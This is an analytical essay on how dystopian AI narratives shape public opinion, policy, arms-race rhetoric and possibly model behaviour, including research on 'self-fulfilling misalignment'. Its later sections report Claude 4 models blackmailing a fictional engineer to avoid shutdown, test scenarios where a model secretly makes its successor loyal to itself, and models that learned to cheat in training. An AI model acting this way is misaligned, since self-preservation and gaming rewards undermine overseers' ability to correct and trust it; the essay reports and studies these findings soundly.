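In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The link was stronger among those whom the researchers had reminded of popular culture before asking their views, but the reminder had little effect on opinion across the whole sample. People who already distrust armed machines may also choose to watch such films, so the link doesn't prove that the films changed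 their minds. Both experiments took place before the war in Ukraine made small attack drones familiar, and opinion may respond differently now.

Americans also give mixed answers about the race to develop AI. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Yet 80% wanted the government to keep rules on safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, and only 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible. A politician could cite this survey to argue for either haste or caution.

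### Whether people are too frightened

In a pilot experiment that Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, participants spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% reported more concern, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal rules for AI. But participants may have said what they thought the researcher hoped to hear, and a survey taken immediately afterwards can't show whether the concern lasts.

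*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment suggesting that stories work better when they are easy to picture and put a human face on the danger. The post adds that vivid stories can go too far, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have done with nuclear power.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March. Median estimates of the risk were between 50% and 70%, at least ten times the 5% that AI researchers typically gave in 2023. But the 89 people who responded had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, so their answers are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

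Critics who call the fear disproportionate need some idea of how large the danger is, which experts dispute. *Big bang, low bar*, a philosopher's defence of taking the risk seriously, argues that even an improbable disaster can deserve attention if it would be big enough. That is a good reason to fund research on extinction, but it doesn't make extinction "likely". Almost half of Americans agreed in 2023 that it was, which is false if the median AI researcher is right. Still, the fear seems to be a low priority for most people, since they rarely mention AI when pollsters ask what the government should do.

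### Testing the distraction charge

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Expert views about missing AI narratives* describes interviews from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, in which experts already worried that stories about superintelligence might distract from more pressing issues.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part only once. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

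In each experiment, one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how significant their impact would be.

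The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating, compared with the control group:

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurred (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

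The headlines made people take existential harm more seriously, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Both increases and the February increase in concern about immediate harm remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The February result is the opposite of what we would expect if talk of existential risk distracted people from immediate harm.

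In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, a fall of 0.42. This is the best evidence for distraction, but after correction the fall narrowly missed the usual standard of significance, and it disappeared in the larger June experiment. Whichever headlines they read, participants in June thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

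Five headlines are little exposure compared with years of films and news, and online volunteers may pay more attention than someone scrolling through a phone. Rating scales also let people express more worry about every risk at once, whereas a parliament has to divide limited time among risks and a foundation has to divide a limited budget. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is suitably cautious, claiming only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

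### Budgets and legislators' attention

US policymakers addressed other harms from AI during the burst of extinction warnings in 2023, which is rough evidence that the warnings did not displace those concerns. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, had warned that talk of extinction could divert resources. She called the order "quite comprehensive".

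The British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 better supports the criticism that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth dealt with risks to society, such as threats to democracy and equality. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to addressing present harms. This division is reasonable if heads of government give those processes as much attention, but they often don't.

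Foundations kept funding organisations that work on AI's present harms after the warnings about extinction began. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's annual support for DAIR, an institute whose research philosophy puts marginalised communities first, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work of this kind. Two grant recipients are a small sample, and the foundations may have planned the grants before the warnings began. They might also have given more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

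Arvind Narayanan, one of the researchers behind the idea of AI as a normal technology, has said he was wrong to worry about distraction. He thought it had not happened among individuals or among groups that lobby on policy, because those concerned with safety and those concerned with ethics had often benefited from each other's work. Others still disagree. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. The review concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

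### Why warnings of extinction have not mobilised many people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that the extinction story has not produced lasting political mobilisation, despite the publicity the 2023 statements received. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

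The researchers tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each American respondent saw four messages at a time, 15 times, and picked the most and least compelling from each set. This forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary scale they might rate every message highly. Jobs and children did best, weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and extinction did worst. Extinction did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six.

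The method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show that the extinction messages had no effect, or that anyone who preferred a message about jobs went on to write to a politician. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. The study was also designed to find the best way to mobilise the public on AI risk, so its conclusions suit campaigners looking for a new approach.

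One counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected both opinion and policy. The researchers reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many had lived through a world war. That makes sense, and it implies that an AI disaster, or a narrow escape from one, could make warnings of extinction more effective. Their test took place in October 2025, before the break-in at Hugging Face or the attacks on volunteer programmers during the British government's tests.

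### Who benefits from the warnings

A company that says its product could end the world is also telling investors how powerful the product is. Rules written in response to the warning may be easier for large companies to afford than for small rivals. Talk of an arms race can help companies win defence contracts. Any of these benefits would give a company a reason to repeat the story, whether or not it is true.

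Swoboda and colleagues question each step of this argument. Company heads may dominate policy discussions, but the reason could be their products rather than their talk of extinction. Companies also publicly express strong concern about immediate harms, because these can damage their brands. Swoboda and colleagues accept that talk about the future could distract people if it was very abstract, concerned only systems that don't yet exist, and openly played down present harm.

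Many of the people who warn about AI also have little to sell. Jack Good described an intelligence explosion decades before there was an AI industry to promote. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers, and Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. MIRI wants governments to stop AI companies from building their most ambitious product. People without shares in these companies can still gain fame or book sales from a frightening prediction, but this is a much weaker motive than the one the companies are accused of having.

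Money from the AI industry goes to both sides of the political fight over regulation. In the United States, groups called super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future, which opposes most regulation, received $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Public First, which wants binding rules for the most advanced models, is connected to a non-profit that received $40 million from Anthropic.

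Leading the Future says that regulation protects established companies and helps China. But one of its donors is the president of one of the biggest of those companies, who would have little reason to spend millions fighting regulation if it protected them so well. The donors' behaviour is therefore evidence against the idea that the whole industry spreads fear to obtain regulation. It does support the narrower charge that some in the industry use the race with China to avoid regulation.

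Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. Its donation could reflect belief in its own warnings or an expectation that rules would burden its rivals more. The defence version of the charge fits Anthropic poorly, since it lost federal business in 2026 rather than let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. To judge its motives on regulation, one would need to see whether it supports rules that would restrict it more than its competitors, such as a limit on the most capable models when its own are in the lead.

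Donors to charities deserve the same scrutiny. Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the call to prohibit superintelligence, and also led an early investment round in Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune has paid for much of the research on extinction risk, invested in that round too. An organisation funded to study extinction has reason to keep finding it plausible, and one funded to study bias has reason to call extinction a distraction. In both cases, donors mostly choose people who already hold these views. A donor's interests are a good reason to check a claim more carefully, but they can't settle whether it is true.

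### What moved voters in November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, in the first American national election in which AI was a prominent issue. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to its clients, lists three worries on which candidates of both parties campaigned: lost jobs, rising utility bills that people blamed on data centres, and the safety of children who spend more and more time with chatbots. It does not list killer robots or extinction.

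Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic campaigns or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account. It had found only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. The new advertisements most often linked the companies and their data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, though some candidates also warned of AI's dangers. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and wanted Democrats to use this message, but it fairly points out that campaigns usually test a message before spending large sums on it.

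Data centres caused trouble for politicians of both parties. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had called his state "the epicenter of AI development", but by August he wanted to restrict data centres in rural areas, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, imposed new limits after his Republican opponent accused him of being too welcoming to developers. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) attributes the change in public opinion to concern about electricity rates, water and jobs.

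In Politico's polling, support for building a data centre within three miles of the respondent's home fell from 37% in January to 24% in late August, while opposition rose from 28% to 41%. On election day, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Gage's count. Someone who votes against a data centre may object only to having it nearby, not to AI itself.

Commentators disagree about how much AI affected the national result of the 2026 midterms. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly attributes the Democrats' success to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. But Hashim (2026) writes in *What the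 blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

Hashim's judgment looks safer. The 56% comes from a question that named AI and combined it with data centres. When the earlier AP-NORC poll let voters name their own priorities, only 3% mentioned technology of any kind. Concern probably grew in the meantime, but the difference in wording makes it impossible to say by how much. The Democrats also won more than 40 House seats from Republicans, a swing large enough to have many causes.

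The super PACs' results don't show that warnings about AI won the election either. Public First backed candidates from both parties who favoured safety rules. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, so a candidate's party probably mattered more than their position on safety. Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races that Gage counts, including its largest bet, a Senate seat in South Carolina. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races backed losers. But a Democratic wave would have defeated many of the AI industry's Republicans anyway.

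Jobs and children, the themes that did best in the 2025 message test, were both prominent a year later. Electricity bills, which did much to make AI a political issue, were not among the six themes tested. All of these concerns are closer to voters' daily lives than superintelligence is, and they gave voters somebody to blame, such as an employer, a chatbot company or the developer of a nearby data centre.

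The new Congress may nevertheless act on the more distant danger. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask companies how they test models before release and to ask the Pentagon how it uses AI in planning wars. Hashim expects a bill early in 2027 that would require testing and government approval for the most powerful models, although it would need President Trump's signature. If it passes, people who voted over their power bills will have helped bring in the kind of rules that those who fear extinction have wanted for years.

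## Whether the story can bring about what it warns of

When people act on a prediction about themselves, they may change whether it comes true. In a 1948 essay, the American sociologist Robert Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail. Customers rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank does fail, because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once.

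Merton also described the self-defeating prophecy, in which people believe a warning and prevent what it predicted. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that old software would misread the year 2000. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, little went wrong on the day, and many people decided that the warning was a false alarm.

The dystopian narrative could work in either way. Talk of a race might start one, and AI models might pick up bad behaviour from stories about treacherous machines. The same stories might also frighten governments into preventing a disaster. The outcome alone won't settle which of these has happened:

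| | The predicted event happens | It doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| People acted differently because of the prediction | Self-fulfilling prophecy, if their actions caused it | Self-defeating prophecy, if their actions prevented it |
| The prediction made no difference | Accurate forecast | Mistaken forecast |

Anyone who claims that a prophecy fulfilled or defeated itself has to show that people knew of it, acted because of it and would have acted differently without it. Historians can look for evidence in dates, diaries and minutes, but they can't rerun the Cold War without the warnings. AI researchers can come much closer to such a test by training the same model with and without the frightening text.

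### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favor. In 1958 US intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting about how many missiles his factories were producing, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961 satellites had photographed much of Soviet territory. The agencies cut their estimate of the existing Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the United States was in fact well ahead.

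Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap. The new administration sped up its missile programmes anyway. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 missiles on submarines, and the Soviet Union was building fast to catch up.

The predicted Soviet lead did not appear in those years, and the belief in it helped to create a gap in America's favour, which gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to build more missiles. But both countries were already developing long-range missiles, and President Eisenhower, who doubted that the Soviets were ahead, had started the Minuteman and submarine programmes. The episode is therefore good evidence that a false belief can speed up an arms race, but not that it can start one. It also suggests that correcting the belief may come too late to stop the build-up, which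 in this case continued after officials knew the belief was false.

### Race talk in Washington

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the dangers of talking about an AI race from the dangers of running one. Even if nobody is racing, such talk can make cooperation and slow public debate look like weakness. An actual race adds pressure to cut corners on safety and raises the risk of conflict.

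Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of two superpowers racing for a decisive advantage in AI is largely untrue, and that people who profit from the story do much to spread it. His *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* argues that American companies are the ones racing to build it, while China has longer-term development goals. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors on a later paper, points out that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy doesn't mention general intelligence or superintelligence. The Chinese government also hasn't made a concerted effort to pool computing power, which a state project to build either would need.

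Some claims about China's AI efforts resemble the claims of a missile gap. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. A few years later Alexandr Wang, who then ran the defence supplier Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Companies that stood to gain were pressing for such increases, but so were official advisers, and nobody has shown how much of the rise came from claims about China.

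President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on 20 January 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, argued that a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies. But DeepSeek released that model the same day Trump revoked the order, and the Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier. The dates show that China's progress gave Sacks a justification for the decision but can't have caused it.

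Officials have also used the race to defend opposite policies. Biden's administration restricted chip sales to keep China from reaching artificial general intelligence first. Sacks wanted Chinese AI systems to run on American chips, so that China would have less reason to make its own. Because the race story can support both policies, it doesn't explain much about why a government chose one of them.

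The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is a clearer case of talk about a race loosening rules. It created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law that slows the delivery of AI (GovCIO Media, *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*). The stated reason is that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future". Kennedy argued in 1960 that an enemy was ahead, but the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, wrote instead of accelerating America's "Military AI Dominance". The board may mostly remove pointless paperwork. If it also waives tests of whether weapons work safely, it will confirm a warning from CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, that the perception of a race could lead countries to rush out unsafe systems.

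### Whether China has taken up the race

The prophecy of an AI race can fulfil itself only if China responds. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that talk of a race can create a security dilemma, in which each new round of spending seems to confirm that the race was already real. They call the idea of the race a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it.

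There is some evidence for the early steps. An American researcher told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai had complained about the opening line of Trump's AI plan, which describes a race for global dominance. The participant said the line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single secondhand remark, but better evidence is hard to get because the Chinese government makes policy in private. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that scholars have to infer the government's intentions from public messages and changes to its rules.

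In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and urged the United States to "avoid provoking a race that all humanity could lose". If they are right, nearly a decade of American talk about a race has not yet produced the Chinese push for superintelligence it describes. This supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the story is false, but it also suggests that telling the story is not very likely to make it true.

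Rivals may also compete regardless of what commentators write. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) treats the contests as real, describing "two barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. In 2017 China announced its aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and most of the American alarm came afterwards. Companies can see one another's products and lose customers to them, so they have reason to hurry even if no one talks about a race.

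A technical advance can draw a rival into competition even without rhetoric about a race. Arbel and Tokson give the example of OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

Rhetoric probably influences how governments compete more than whether they do. A government that expects a race may drop safety rules or refuse talks that it would otherwise accept. It may then find it hard to change its mind. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study of national AI strategies in China, the United States, France and Germany, which found a "lock-in" effect in which governments that have invested and made promises need results to justify both.

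### How a model might learn from stories about AI

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token, a short piece of text, in an enormous collection of web pages, books and articles. To predict a thriller well, the model has to learn how thrillers tend to go, including that a ship's computer usually fights back when the crew threatens to switch it off.

This stage is called pretraining. In post-training, developers teach the model to answer as a helpful assistant, partly by rewarding good answers. But because the assistant is also an AI, in situations that post-training didn't cover it may act the way its pretraining text suggests AIs act. Researchers call the possible result self-fulfilling misalignment.

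Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. One version was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most text about AI, about 9% of the collection, including documents that mentioned fictional villains such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of machine-written documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the total. AIs behaved badly in the documents for one of these versions and well in those for the other.

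The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between an acceptable and an unacceptable action in more than 4,000 situations. One situation came from *AI 2027*, and asked whether the model would secretly make its successor loyal to itself. Before post-training, the models chose the unacceptable action this often:

| What the model read | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
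|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about AI made the models choose worse actions, since removing that text lowered both rates. But the filter removed nearly everything about AI, not just the frightening parts, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of dystopian stories. The added bad examples had a small effect on familiar situations and none on the others. Each question had only two choices, so random guessing would give 50%, and a model that scores 51% is far from reliably treacherous. The good examples had by far the largest effect.

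Post-training weakened these differences without erasing them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained with good examples. The model trained with extra bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because it had learned to recognise bad behaviour and was easier to correct. But when the researchers saved the bad examples for late in pretraining, the harm survived post-training. An earlier post about *Alignment Pretraining* also reported that further training on harmless tasks unrelated to safety moved models back towards their behaviour before post-training.

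The models were small, and the researchers trained only one of each kind. A multiple-choice answer is also a poor guide to what an agent would do with real tools. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested these points on a model about the size of its o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but not in safety.

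On the multiple-choice questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together. In more realistic conversations and agent tasks, the differences mostly disappeared. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on text about bad AIs did better than the one trained on text about good AIs. That result makes it hard to believe that a modest amount of extra text about bad AIs would corrupt a commercial model. But all three copies had already been trained on ordinary internet text, so the experiment can't show how a model would behave if its training had included no frightening stories about AI.

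### Science fiction and Claude

Anthropic has made the strongest public claim that such stories matter. In tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The company said it believed the source of this behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in The Next Web, 2026).

The research behind that statement is more cautious. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a test when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. This suggests that the model was partly playing a character it had read about, and that its safety training worked mainly when the AI was called Claude.

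Anthropic also trained models on new stories in which an AI behaves admirably. Training on these stories and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%, though few of the stories had anything to do with blackmail. Unlike the improvement in OpenAI's test, this kind of improvement lasted through later training with rewards. The results may differ partly because Anthropic's later training included safety, which OpenAI had left out.

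However, Kutasov and colleagues added good stories without removing the bad ones, so the improvement doesn't prove that the bad stories caused the problem. They also got excellent results from a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, which didn't involve rogue machines. Claude may have needed better moral reasoning in general more than better fictional AIs to imitate.

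### Rewards as a rival explanation

A model can also learn to misbehave when training rewards misbehaviour, such as cheating on a test. Kutasov and colleagues thought it unlikely that rewards had caused the blackmail, because the model's conduct improved as reward-based training went on. They blamed gaps in safety training, which at the time consisted mostly of chat and rarely had the model act as an agent with tools.

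In other work at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more widely, according to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026). The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers gave the models documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad. Rewards taught the models to cheat, but what they had read about cheats seems to have influenced how they behaved afterwards.

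AI Futures Project has been accused of making the scenario in *AI 2027* more likely by publishing it. Its reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that post-training affects a model's behavior more than pretraining text does, and will matter even more as companies train agents for longer on difficult tasks. Claude, for example, doesn't usually act like the Terminator, although its training data includes many stories about him. The reply appeared before the 2026 experiments, which only partly support it. OpenAI's results fit it well, but Tice and colleagues found that pretraining text still made a large difference after post-training.

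### Whether people should stop telling it

Even if frightening stories do harm models, one more would make almost no difference, so writers have little reason to keep quiet. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of text about AIs behaving badly to the training data, roughly equal to 40,000 novels of 100,000 words each. This raised the rate of bad choices by six percentage points in one set of situations and did not change it in the other.

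Silence about these dangers would also have serious drawbacks. Engineers need to describe how a system might deceive them before they can test for it, and legislators can't regulate a danger that nobody will discuss. Developers have an option with much smaller drawbacks, because they choose what their models read and can leave documents out or add better ones. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples worked far better than removing text about AI, but it lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. Many of those examples described an AI that considered the harmful action and rejected it, so someone had to imagine the harm in order to write them.

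Filtering training data still makes sense for some material. A detailed account of how monitors catch a deceptive model could help a model avoid them, and a company can leave that account out of training while people still read it. The AI Futures Project adds that if a superintelligence's behavior depends on which stories it read, its developers will already have failed.

### Reagan and *The Day After*

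A frightening story may instead help prevent what it warns of. The favourite example is *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. President Reagan watched it at Camp David on 10 October 1983, over a month before ABC broadcast it to about 100 million people, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". In 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the INF Treaty, which abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles. The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, later denied the popular story that, after the signing, Reagan sent him a telegram giving the film some of the credit.

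The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that Reagan turned towards cooperation in the months after he saw the film, well before Gorbachev took power. But she also gave weight to a Pentagon briefing on plans for nuclear war, and to a NATO exercise in November 1983 that seems to have alarmed Soviet leaders. The historian Paul Lettow has shown that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons for many years. In 1981, two years before the film, Reagan had proposed scrapping the missiles that the treaty later covered.

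Reagan's diary entry concludes that the United States must do all it can to have a deterrent and to see that there is never a nuclear war, so it doesn't show a simple conversion either. New American missiles began arriving in West Germany within days of the broadcast, and surveys from the time found little change in viewers' opinions on nuclear policy. The film probably strengthened a fear Reagan already had, but to turn that fear into a treaty he also needed a Soviet leader willing to sign one. The makers of *Slaughterbots* showed their film to diplomats in 2017 and offered a clear remedy, but nine years later Russia and the United States were still blocking a binding treaty.

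There is a similar story about AI. In 2023 President Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, also at Camp David, and that October he signed his executive order on AI safety. Bruce Reed, then his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the film had given Biden more to worry about. By then Biden had also met scientists and company heads and seen AI-generated fakes of himself, so the order would very likely have come without the film. Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after Biden signed it.
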